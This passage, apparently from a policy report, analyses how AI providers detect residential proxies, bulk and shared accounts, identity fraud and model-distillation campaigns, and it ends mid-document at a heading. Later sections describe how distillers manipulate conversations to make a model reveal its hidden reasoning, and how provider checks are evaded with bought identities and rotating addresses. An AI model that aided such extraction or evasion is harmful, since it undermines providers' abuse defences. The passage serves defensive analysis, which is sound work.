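These tests differ from what an AI provider would face. More than half of the 11,000 other connections ran between exit nodes and the proxy operators' gateways, and a destination website never sees those. The rest came from other researchers' public recordings. In *Beyond RTT* (2026), Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues object that recordings from a different environment can introduce differences unrelated to residential proxies. A classifier might learn to recognise the recording conditions instead.

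Ali and colleagues recorded direct and proxied traffic on the same emulated Android phone, which ran EarnApp, Bright Data's bandwidth-sharing app, while a script browsed the web to imitate an ordinary user. They compared 10,000 direct connections with 1,643 proxied ones to the same 100 websites. Using the first 20 packets, their classifier found 98.15 per cent of the proxied connections in the test and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of the direct ones.

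That 0.2 per cent was four connections out of 2,000. The direct traffic came from one scripted browser in one place, and the proxied traffic came from one company's network. The researchers recorded all the traffic on the phone, whereas a website would measure the packets at its own server, where their timing would differ. Detection is harder still for an AI provider's API because most of its legitimate traffic comes from software. None of these studies tested a detector on API traffic.

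An internet provider is better placed than an AI company to recognise this traffic, because it can see the long-lasting connection between an exit node and its gateway. Ali and colleagues identified these connections with 99.42 per cent precision and 98.08 per cent recall. Internet providers could use this method to warn households. An AI company sees only the proxied request, so it would need internet providers' cooperation to detect these connections.

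Timing is also an unreliable clue if operators hide the extra delay. When Ali and colleagues simulated an operator that did so, the recall of Huang and colleagues' strongest classifier fell from 99 per cent to 8 per cent. Ali and colleagues knew of no residential proxy company doing anything so sophisticated, perhaps because few internet providers try to detect such proxies yet. They did not repeat the simulation from a website's position, though they expect a similar effect. The test in *BADPASS* times a different part of the exchange, so its recall may fall by a different amount.

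### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

How much a provider can trust a flag depends on how common residential proxies are among its visitors. If 1,000 of 100,000 sign-ups come through residential proxies, a detector that flags 95 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the rest would flag 950 proxied sign-ups and 1,980 direct ones. Only about 32 per cent of the flagged sign-ups would be proxied.

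If a share *p* of sign-ups are proxied, and the detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the others, then the share of flags that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies the published error rates to the same imaginary 100,000 sign-ups.

| Detector | Proxied sign-ups flagged | Direct sign-ups flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
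| Huang and colleagues, five-packet classifier | 930 | 3,920 | 19% |
| Huang and colleagues, simpler classifier | 888 | 1,891 | 32% |
| Ali and colleagues, website's view | 982 | 198 | 83% |
| Chiapponi and colleagues, 50-millisecond threshold | 981 | 40 | 96% |

The five-packet classifier had a precision of 93 per cent in its own test, where about a third of the connections were proxied. With the same error rates, its precision here is 19 per cent. Ali and colleagues saw the same effect when they removed proxied connections from their test data. Precision was 96 per cent when proxied connections made up 5 per cent of the data, and 71 per cent when they made up 0.5 per cent. The smallest test had only ten proxied connections, so those percentages are rough.

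Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few proxied sign-ups. If the illustrative detector caught every proxied sign-up, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 32 to 34 per cent. If it instead wrongly flagged 1 per cent of direct sign-ups rather than 2, the share would rise to 49 per cent. The usefulness of the timing comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the 0.04 per cent false-alarm rate in the *BADPASS* experiment would hold for real visitors. If the rate were 1 per cent, about half of its alarms would also be false.

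The real proportion of proxied sign-ups at AI companies is not public. If it were one in 1,000, fewer than 5 per cent of the illustrative detector's alarms would be correct. During a bulk registration campaign, the proportion might be much higher, and a much larger share of the detector's alarms would then be correct.

Even a correct alarm only shows how someone connected. Some of the 950 people might be researchers, or customers who bought a residential proxy for privacy. The calculation also assumes that the detector classifies connections. A list that flags addresses has another source of error, because it can correctly identify a proxy address but wrongly flag the person using it.

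### Who else uses the address

An enumerator may correctly record the address of a phone with proxyware even though hundreds of other customers share that address through carrier-grade NAT. IPHub acknowledges that false positives concentrate on shared addresses, including those of mobile carriers.

IP addresses shared by many subscribers carry a large part of the internet's traffic. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) used a week of request counts from Akamai, a company that delivers web content for other sites, to look for addresses whose traffic rose and fell smoothly every day. A single household's traffic is irregular, but the irregularities average out when many people share an address. In tests, groups of 75 or more subscribers consistently produced the smooth pattern.

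Fewer than 2 per cent of the active IPv4 addresses met the test, but they produced more than 40 per cent of the traffic. On average, each carried over 30 times as much traffic as each of the others. A provider that counts its mistakes by address will therefore underestimate how many people those mistakes affect. The shared addresses carried between 25 and 54 per cent of traffic, depending on the country, and their share grew steadily between January 2024 and October 2025. Most of this traffic came from internet providers, but 14 per cent came from cloud companies, largely because of services that forward many users' traffic.

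The harm also varies by region. Giotsas and Fayed explain that organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, leaving fewer for regions that came online later. African networks, where carrier-grade NAT is common, also appear to put more customers behind each address. A rule that treats every address the same will therefore interrupt more people in Africa than in the United States.

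*GuardSec* (2026) gives a small example from a website of the same name, which helps people in Africa check for online fraud and also examines their connections. In 23.4 per cent of recorded sessions, the site flagged the visitor's address as belonging to a VPN or similar service. Of the addresses, 4.2 per cent had been reported for abuse, and most of these were shared addresses at places such as universities and cyber-cafés. Visitors to such a site may care more about security than most people and so be more likely to use a VPN. But a provider that refused every flagged address would have turned away nearly a quarter of these sessions, including those of people who used a VPN only for privacy.

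Providers can reduce this harm by identifying shared addresses first. Hsu and colleagues' method needs only hourly request counts for each address, so a large AI provider could try it on its own logs. Cloudflare trained a classifier on about 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and similar addresses, and nearly 900,000 single-subscriber addresses. Giotsas and Fayed report that it was 98 per cent accurate. It mainly erred by mistaking VPN and similar addresses for carrier-grade NAT, often because broadband customers used neighbouring addresses. Residential proxies are likely to cause the same confusion, since many of their exit nodes are behind carrier-grade NAT. An internet standards document published in May 2026 proposes a way for network operators to declare which of their addresses many customers share, although Hsu and colleagues are not sure it will be widely adopted.

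### Blocking or asking for more

In the illustrative case, blocking every flagged sign-up would stop 950 proxied sign-ups but also turn away 1,980 direct customers. The provider could instead ask all 2,930 to complete a further check, such as confirming a payment card. If 95 per cent of the direct customers completed it, the provider would lose 99 of them. The number of proxied sign-ups stopped would depend on how hard the check is to pass, and some abusers already buy what they need to pass such checks.

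A flag is more likely to be correct when the provider already has another reason to suspect the account. If 1,000 accounts were already under suspicion, for example because they shared payment details, and 200 of them used residential proxies, the same detector would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag 16, so 92 per cent of its flags would be correct. This assumes that the detector is no more likely to err on accounts that are already under suspicion, which might be false if they belonged to students on one university network.

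The right response also depends on the detection method. An entry on an address list is a reason for a further check, and it should expire within days unless someone sees the exit node again. A timing comparison can support a firmer response, such as refusing a free trial, because the response can be limited to that connection without affecting other people at the address. Before relying on timing, a provider should measure the error rate among customers it already trusts, especially those on mobile networks. Neither method gives a good enough reason to close the account of a paying customer with a long and ordinary record.

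## Do identity and payment checks stop bulk account creation?

Identity and payment checks can stop bulk registration when they make an account cost more than an operator can earn from it. They work best against people who farm free trials, because each trial brings in little money. They work much less well against relay services and companies that distill models, which may get enough value from an account to justify buying a real person's identity.

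### What a new account has to cost

Bans and per-account limits achieve little if a replacement account is almost free. Didit, a company that sells identity checks, argues in *The Hydra Account Problem* that an operator who faces a stricter limit adds more accounts.

The provider can respond by making each identity more expensive. If an account costs an operator *C* dollars to open and the operator resells its usage at a fraction *d* of the official price, the operator breaks even after *C*/*d* dollars of usage, valued at official prices. Relay services often charge about a tenth of the official price, so for each extra dollar an account costs, it has to last for about another $10 of usage before the operator breaks even.

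The table applies this to three prices. The two phone prices are averages from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which covers the year to July 2025. The third, cited by Qian, is the black-market price of iris scans registered with Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by their eyes. Nobody took those scans to open AI accounts, so the last row is only a rough guide.

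| What the operator buys for each account | Price | Usage needed to break even | Cost of replacing 5,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone verification | $0.26 | $2.60 | $1,300 |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | $49.30 | $24,650 |
| A recruited person's identity | Up to $30 | Up to $300 | Up to $150,000 |

In *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, Lin and Wang of the payment company Stripe report that its fraud tool blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI businesses in two months, saving them an estimated $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 a trial, and a trial might resell for 80 cents. At that price, an operator could still make money after paying for an American phone number, but not after paying for a Japanese one.

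Abusers who get larger credits can afford more expensive identities. Amazon's cloud business gives new customers $100 of credit, which might resell for $10, enough to buy a phone number in either country but not a $30 identity. According to Okta, Anthropic gives start-ups between $25,000 and $100,000 of credit. Even $25,000 of credit could resell for $2,500, so a fake start-up would be worth creating under any of these checks. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for start-ups, educational accounts and security research programmes, which it called the routes abusers most often exploit.

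Companies that distill models are harder to price out. At $30 each, the almost 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba would have cost about $750,000, or less than 3 cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges. A company of Alibaba's size could pay that, though it might have more trouble finding 25,000 willing people.

### Phone numbers

In a phone check, the customer enters a code sent by text message. This takes an honest user a few seconds, but it shuts out people without a phone and gives the provider a number that may identify the customer. Bulk registrants buy the codes from businesses that run large banks of SIM cards. The Cambridge researchers track these businesses' prices for more than 500 platforms. One of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say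 researchers* (2025).

The advertised price of a verification code can understate the cost of verifying an account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21 per cent of the time, and codes from another more than 90 per cent. At the lower rate, a 26-cent code works out to about $1.24 per verified account. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the type of number. Many platforms recognise and refuse virtual numbers from business phone services, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

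Some platforms also ban the IP address after a failed registration, so phone and IP checks reinforce each other. An operator using poor-quality phone numbers loses an address with each failed code and needs a steady supply of new addresses, which residential proxies can provide.

Price differences between countries are the best evidence that checks can raise prices. A verification costs about 19 times as much in Japan as in the United States, and the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. An AI company gains little if it accepts numbers from everywhere, because operators will buy the cheapest. Telegram and WhatsApp show an account's number to other users, so someone who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number. Verifications average $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, compared with $0.08 for Meta.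 An AI company could require a customer's phone number, card and IP address to come from the same country, but an American number costs only $0.26 and a residential proxy can supply an American IP address.

According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, opening a ChatGPT account no longer requires a phone number, but generating an organisation's first API key does.

### Payment cards and free trials

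Requiring a payment card shuts out more honest users, including many young people and people whose cards don't work abroad. It also lets the provider compare card issuers, billing addresses and card histories across accounts, and an operator who reuses a card links those accounts. Operators get round this with stolen cards or, as in Alibaba's pool of accounts, virtual cards, which are card numbers issued without a physical card.

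A payment company can see a card's history at many businesses, whereas an AI company sees only its own customers. Stripe's fraud tool, Radar, checks whether a card has been used for trials elsewhere and whether those trials led to successful payments. It also checks for virtual card number ranges and temporary email domains. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, says that the voice company ElevenLabs used it to block 2,000 people a day from abusing its free tier.

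Most of the public data on fraud at AI companies comes from Stripe, which sells fraud-prevention tools, and its figures vary. Bakouch links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people opening multiple accounts. In an interview with the publication Every, Stripe put the share at about 7 per cent. Lin and Wang report that Stripe detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials across all kinds of business in February 2026 as in November 2025. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* cites a Stripe figure of 3.3 million risky sign-ups blocked in one month for eight AI businesses. The problem is clearly large, but some of the growth in detected abuse may come from better detection.

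It is also unclear how many honest people Radar turns away. Lin and Wang give its accuracy on trials as 90 per cent. If that means it correctly classifies 90 per cent of abusive trials and 90 per cent of honest ones, and one trial in six is abusive, about 36 per cent of the trials it blocks would be honest.

One of Stripe's success stories raises the same doubt. In *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc*, Roberts (2026) reports that after one AI company blocked fraudulent accounts, the share of prospects who became paying customers rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, the company must have blocked 88 per cent of its prospects. Either fraudsters targeted it unusually heavily, or Radar also blocked many legitimate users who were only curious.

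These checks matter more at sign-up than afterwards because abusers act quickly. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, told Roberts that abusers use software agents to consume a trial's tokens within minutes, before a fraud team can investigate. Trial abuse had raised one start-up's cost of acquiring a customer to $500.

Some companies have therefore stopped offering trials. Vo (2026), in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, describes losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year at ChatPRD, her AI service for product managers. She tried several business and technical controls before ending free trials. Ending trials removes the abuser's reward, but honest customers have to pay before they know whether they want the product.

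Okta argues for the less drastic measure of requiring a passkey at sign-up. A passkey is a login credential stored on a phone, computer or security key and unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN. Okta has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, and expects them to make automated registration too expensive. But Okta sells sign-up systems that support passkeys, and fraudsters have had little reason to try using them because few services require one. A passkey also shows only that somebody has a device, and SIM farm operators already have racks of devices.

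Simple checks can still stop careless operators. Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at an AI video company over three years, all from 251 IP addresses. That averages about 420 attempts per address, so even a high cap on registrations per address would have blocked most of them.

### Companies and their owners

In business verification, a customer must show that a registered company is behind the account. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant may act for the company. An established firm can provide these with some paperwork, but a student or an informal research group may have no registration. Someone registering accounts in bulk would need a company for each one, and companies leave public records that investigators can compare.

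The check matters most for regional restrictions because of Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025. Anthropic's reason was that governments such as China's can compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic also feared that these companies would distill Claude to develop competing models.

Anthropic bans any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, including companies more than 50 per cent owned from there. The ban could therefore also cover a company in which a Chinese firm holds only 40 per cent of the shares but has the right to appoint the directors. Indirect ownership is harder to judge. If a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore firm, which owns 60 per cent of a British one, the Chinese company controls both but has only a 36 per cent economic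 stake in the British firm. The general ban on control would seem to cover the British firm, although a test based only on that stake would not.

Applying the rule requires knowing who owns each customer. Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative for a photo ID, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. These show that the company exists and who is applying, but may not reveal an owner in another country. Didit sells a check of company registries, owners and officers from $2 per company, but the registries may be incomplete or list an intermediary as the owner. The shell company that Anthropic says MiniMax used for its relay service had no obvious links to MiniMax.

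The rule also shuts out honest users. An engineer at a Chinese company's Singapore office can't use Claude for work of any kind, while OpenAI serves some companies in the same position.

### Photo ID and selfies

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a physical government ID and a live selfie. Its contractor, Persona, runs the check and rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs and student cards. The request may appear when a user opens certain features or when Anthropic suspects abuse. Anthropic says the warning signs include reselling Claude and connecting from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. It also says it bans accounts that fail the check.

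OpenAI began asking API customers for government ID a year earlier, but as a condition for using more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Customers who fail verification keep the access they already have, so a fraudster who wants only the ordinary models has no reason to attempt it.

OpenAI allows each person to verify only one account or organisation. This limit matters as much as the price of an identity, because if one recruit could verify 20 accounts, a $30 identity would add only $1.50 to the cost of each. Providers can also compare faces to find people who use several documents, and Didit includes such a search in its 33-cent identity check. This doesn't help against an operator who recruits a different person for every account.

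Qian reports that when fake documents and AI-generated video fail to pass an identity check, recruiters travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and pay people to complete it themselves. Her evidence comes from informal conversations and desk research, so it shows that people in the trade know of the practice, but not how common it is. The Worldcoin iris scans, which dealers collected from people in Cambodia and Kenya, are a better-documented precedent.

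An operator may not need to recruit anyone, because other criminals sell accounts that have already passed a check. *SecuritySnack*, an investigation by the security company DomainTools, found shops selling TikTok accounts verified under China's real-name rules and Google advertising accounts with a trusted history. The advertising accounts cost from £5 to €300. Other listings included accounts at Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Claude.

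Much of the harm falls on the people whose identities are traded. Qian warns that a face and document collected for an AI account can later be used to open a fraudulent bank account or make a deepfake, and that the person pictured may face the legal consequences. The check also leaves the provider with records that name somebody who may never have used the model, and an investigator who trusts them will start with the wrong person.

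### Have the checks raised prices or cut abuse?

The prices above suggest that these checks can stop bulk account creation. If a real person's identity costs close to $30, an ID check makes an account roughly a hundred times as expensive as an American phone check does. That would make most trial farming unprofitable, but a $200 subscription that provides far more than $200 of usage could still cover the cost.

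The results so far are less encouraging. In July 2026, three months after Anthropic introduced its ID checks, Okta still found Claude access on sale for 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. All 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also took place after the checks began.

These facts are weak evidence against ID checks in general, because Anthropic asks only some users for ID. Qian was still using Claude from mainland China in May without being asked to verify her identity. Relay operators may have kept prices low by using accounts that never triggered a check. Residential proxies could help them do this, since a provider has less reason to check an account that seems to belong to an ordinary household.

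Anthropic has not said how many people it has asked for ID, or how many failed the check. Independent researchers could measure the effect of the checks by recording the daily price of verified Claude accounts, as the Cambridge researchers do for social media accounts. A rising price would suggest that the checks were working, even if relays stayed open.

### Trusted access for sensitive capabilities

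Providers also use identity checks to decide who may use their most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is based on the principle that access should grow with trust and validation, according to the company's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams in April 2026, alongside a model that refuses fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

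Members of OpenAI's trusted cyber access program must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September, individuals have also needed a passkey stored on a hardware device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those without one return to the standard level of access. Anthropic has a similar scheme, which accepts only paying customers. It moved from one level of access to three in October, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

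Anthropic also wants to verify users in biology, where its filters can't detect a user's intent. One banned researcher used Claude to build an atlas of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, but the atlas could also have helped someone design a paralysing agent. Anthropic's filters didn't block most of the work because they are meant to keep known biological weapons from novices. Anthropic concluded that verifying users is the only safe way to offer such capabilities.

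Thorough vetting is more practical for thousands of specialists than for millions of ordinary users. A provider can ask for an employer, a publication record or a reference, which are harder to fake than a selfie. Trusted accounts are also more valuable to thieves and to relay operators, who need only one account to serve many customers. OpenAI's passkey rule makes a stolen password useless by itself, but it can't stop specialists from sharing access deliberately. The provider still has to detect when many people start using one specialist's account.

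### Privacy and people without documents

TechRadar reports that some Claude users worried that Anthropic would store their documents or use them for other purposes. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example to decide an appeal. It also says that it doesn't use the images to train models, and that Persona may use them only for verification and fraud prevention.

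These promises limit how the companies use the images but don't protect them from theft. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers who breached a customer service supplier might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Verification also links a real name to an account's prompts, which could endanger a journalist or dissident if a government demanded the records.

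Other people can't pass the check at all. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a physical document, and OpenAI accepts ID only from countries it supports. Valid documents sometimes fail too. In *Organization could not be verified*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a paying customer complains that a passport, a driving licence and a national ID card all failed. Another user in the thread reports being locked out after two attempts with a valid ID. Two complaints aren't enough to tell how often this happens. OpenAI says its staff can't override a result, but Anthropic lets people ask for a review.

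Didit proposes verifying only customers who present some risk, such as those asking for large quotas or behaving suspiciously. In the earlier example of 100,000 sign-ups, checking everyone would cost $33,000 at Didit's price, while checking only the 2,930 that the detector flagged would cost less than $1,000. About 97,000 people would not have to show their ID, though most of those who did would still be honest.

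### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential would let people prove that they were real, and had not already registered, without giving their names. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a version of this in *Personhood credentials*. A typical scheme would work as follows:

1. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential, which their phone stores.
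2. When they sign up for an AI service, the phone combines a secret in the credential with the service's name to produce a pseudonym. It also produces a mathematical proof that a valid credential lies behind the pseudonym, without revealing which one.
3. The service stores the pseudonym. If the same person tries to open a second account there, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the service can refuse. At a different service the phone produces a different one, so the two companies can't match their records.

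A ban would then still apply if the person changed their email address, phone number and payment card, and a breach of the AI company would expose no passports. The credential could also prove that the person lives in a supported country, which an IP address can't do.

It would not stop people from selling or lending their credentials. The operator would still need a new person for every account, at perhaps $30 each, and the service would know even less about who that person was. Anyone who lost or sold a credential might also be locked out of every service that required one.

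Who is excluded would depend on the issuers. Allowing several that accept different kinds of evidence would help people who have no passport, but it would also weaken the limit on accounts, because someone with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts. Anthropic also can't use personal credentials to find out who owns a company, and a provider offering advanced biology would probably want to know a researcher's name and institution. Personal credentials would suit free trials and ordinary accounts better.

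## Can abuse be found by what accounts do instead of where they connect from?

Large-scale abuse leaves patterns that borrowed IP addresses and bought identities don't remove. Anyone who runs thousands of accounts for one purpose has to divide the work among them, pay for them and replace the ones the provider bans. A provider can look for signs of this by comparing accounts. Small-scale abuse leaves far fewer signs. Providers have also begun to restrict what an abuser can get out of a model, which makes undetected accounts less valuable.

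### Ten ordinary accounts

Suppose ten accounts each send an AI provider 60 requests a week, all asking for worked solutions to programming exercises from a public collection of 3,000. Each account has its own name, email address and payment card, and connects from a different home. Thousands of honest customers use the service in much the same way, so no single account looks suspicious.

Account linking depends on what the ten have in common. Suppose each account sends its requests in 12 ten-minute bursts, and a working week contains 240 such periods. Two unrelated customers would be active in the same period 12 × 12 / 240 = 0.6 times a week on average. If they picked exercises at random, they would have 60 × 60 / 3,000 = 1.2 in common. Ten accounts make 45 pairs, so ten unrelated customers would produce about 54 matching exercises. The invented pool looks quite different:

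| What the provider compares | Ten unrelated customers | The pool |
|---|---|---|
| Active periods that two accounts share in a week | 0.6 on average | 10 of 12 |
| Matching exercises across all 45 pairs | About 54 | None |
| Cards from an issuer that 2 per cent of customers use | 0.2 on average | 10 |

The pool never repeats an exercise because its operator gains little by paying for the same answer twice. Ten strangers could not avoid repeats because none of them knows what the others have asked. Nothing in the table depends on IP addresses, so using residential proxies would not change it.

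A ban can provide further evidence that accounts are linked. If the provider closes four of the accounts and four new ones continue from the next exercise on the list, the same operator almost certainly runs both sets. Just Security reports that in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

Some groups of accounts look coordinated for innocent reasons. Students in a programming class might work through the same exercises at the same time, on accounts their school pays for. Unlike the accounts in the pool, though, they would repeat one another's questions. Any one of these signals could mislead a provider, so it needs several that don't share an innocent explanation.

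### Lessons from fake accounts on social networks

Social networks faced a similar problem years earlier, when people began selling Likes and followers from fake accounts. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used to find groups of accounts that had liked the same pages at around the same times. A seller could avoid detection by using fewer accounts on each page or spreading the Likes over a longer period, but would then have fewer Likes to sell.

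*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014), by Cao, Yang and colleagues, extends the idea to other kinds of activity. Their system, SynchroTrap, scores two accounts by dividing the number of actions they share by the number of different actions they took between them. Two accounts in the invented pool share 10 active periods out of 14, which gives a score of 0.71. Two unrelated customers would score about 0.03. SynchroTrap then groups high-scoring accounts into clusters. Within a month, it found more than 2 million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns on Facebook and Instagram.

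SynchroTrap's results also suggest which signals would still work against residential proxies. It matched logins and photo uploads that came from the same IP address at about the same time, which an operator can defeat by rotating addresses. It matched Likes by page, and the operator can't avoid that because the customer has paid for Likes on that page. A company that distills a model also can't easily change its target, because it wants particular abilities.

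Matching activity across accounts is harder for an AI provider than for Facebook, because a Facebook page has a fixed identifier, while the same question can be worded in many ways. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, reaching about 5 billion for 100,000 accounts, so a provider has to begin with accounts that already share something unusual, such as a payment card or an odd prompt.

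### From accounts to the organisation behind them

A rare detail shared by two accounts is better evidence of a link than a common one. Accounts with the same card number probably belong to the same person, family or business, while accounts with cards from the same bank may be unrelated. An unusual combination of browser details, such as version, language and screen size, can also identify a machine fairly well. API traffic comes from software other than a browser and usually reveals fewer of these details.

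Prompts can also help identify abuse. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. This would be unremarkable from one customer, but it becomes evidence of distillation when variations arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

DeepSeek's traffic followed a different pattern. According to Just Security, the company used Claude as a reward model, which scores another model's answers so that training can favour the good ones. Such requests pair a new answer with the same scoring instructions each time. Honest companies also use one model to score another's answers when they test their products, so a provider would need to know the scale and purpose of the scoring before calling it abuse.

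TechInformed reports that Anthropic responded with classifiers that look for coordinated distillation, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. Unlike the classifiers that detect residential proxies, these examine content and behaviour, so they can still work when every request comes from a different home connection.

Once a provider has linked the accounts, it can try to establish which organisation controls them, as Anthropic did in its February cases. Anthropic excludes whole companies from its service, so after it attributes a pool of accounts to an excluded company, it has grounds to close related accounts that have not yet done anything unusual.

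Attribution takes time, and the operator keeps collecting answers until the provider acts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, according to AI News. Watching the campaign gave Anthropic better evidence of who was behind it. Banning each account as soon as it looked suspicious would have stopped some of the collection sooner, but it would have shown the operator which behaviour to change. If a provider bans the whole pool at once, the operator learns less from the bans and has to pay more for replacement accounts.

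Investigators can't do this for every account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million accounts banned for all violations between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. At that rate, the 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure equal about three days of bans. Automated systems must make most of these decisions, and one wrong link between accounts can lead to a wrongful ban. If the system links account A to B through a payment card, and B to C through an IP address that hundreds of phone customers share, banning A's operator may also ban C, which has no connection to A.

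Account linking also does little against stolen keys, since the name and payment details behind a stolen key belong to the victim. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To catch this kind of misuse, a provider has to compare an account's current activity with its past activity. If a company's account has used Claude to answer customers' emails for a year and suddenly starts probing other companies' computers, the company has probably lost control of its key.

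### The warning signs in the agencies' advisory

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies watch how much a customer uses compared with the price of the subscription, whether a new account immediately uses its full allowance, and whether an account has as much traffic as a large business. All three can be measured without knowing where the customer is.

The first is the ratio of what a customer's usage would cost at API prices to what the customer pays. A customer who pays $200 a month and uses $2,000 worth of the model has a ratio of 10. Shared accounts tend to have high ratios because several people use up the allowance that one person would have left unused. But a keen programmer can reach the same ratio alone. Round-the-clock use no longer shows that an account has several users either, because software agents now work through the night. The ratio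 doesn't help with customers who pay per token, because their payments rise with their use.

Heavy use by a new account is a better sign of abuse on free trials, where the abuser wants to use up the free tokens before anyone notices, than on paid plans. Paying customers often subscribe because they have just reached a limit somewhere else, so they arrive with work waiting.

The third sign would have flagged the accounts in Alibaba's campaign at its peak, when they averaged about 860 requests a day. It would have missed the accounts in Moonshot's, which averaged about six. An operator who knows all three thresholds can stay below them by spreading the work over more accounts, but has to pay for the extra accounts, so the thresholds can still raise the cost of abuse.

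### Making each account less useful

Restricting what the model reveals works even against accounts that a provider has not identified. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a copied model's capability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has. The brief names chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, as a prime target. With the reasoning, the copied model can learn to imitate how an answer is reached as well as the answer itself.

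Providers can hide a model's full reasoning and show the customer only a summary. Distillers have responded by trying to make the model repeat the hidden reasoning. AI News reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another attempt, which began in the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated conversations until the model reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

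In November, OpenAI described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. They combine changes to the model's training with restrictions on individual requests and investigations of whole campaigns. O'Shei (2026) explains two of the restrictions in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Classifiers check whether the model has copied its reasoning into the instructions it sends to outside tools. The API also ties the protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed, so the person can't change the context and then ask the model to explain its earlier reasoning.

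In OpenAI's own test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attempts succeeded at the same rates, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for each success instead of about two. An account sending only six requests a day to look ordinary would take 83 days, on average, to succeed once. If the provider records the failed attempts, they also become evidence against the account. The result is strong, but the test can only include attack methods OpenAI already knows about.

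Hiding the reasoning also affects honest developers. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. If they can't see it, an agent that has stopped following instructions may run longer before anyone intervenes. Dropping the reasoning after earlier messages are edited may also inconvenience developers whose programs shorten or correct those messages for ordinary reasons.

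It is not clear how much hiding the reasoning protects the model. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) object that researchers usually test a copied model immediately after distillation. A real copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Some defences that looked effective before this extra training failed after it. They also found that data easily available from current APIs improved a copied model's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

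OpenAI found the opposite in its own experiment on coding and defensive security. Models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. Both results may be right, since more reinforcement learning might have closed the gap. Javaheri and colleagues also tested approximate reconstructions of the reasoning, which may contain more of the useful detail than a short summary.

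Their paper suggests that a copier with enough computing power can make up for much of what a provider hides. The paper came out in September, before OpenAI published its November results, so it does not show that the newest restrictions fail. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that work on batches of requests could be more effective than those that protect one answer at a time, which is another reason to compare accounts.

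### Anthropic's October results

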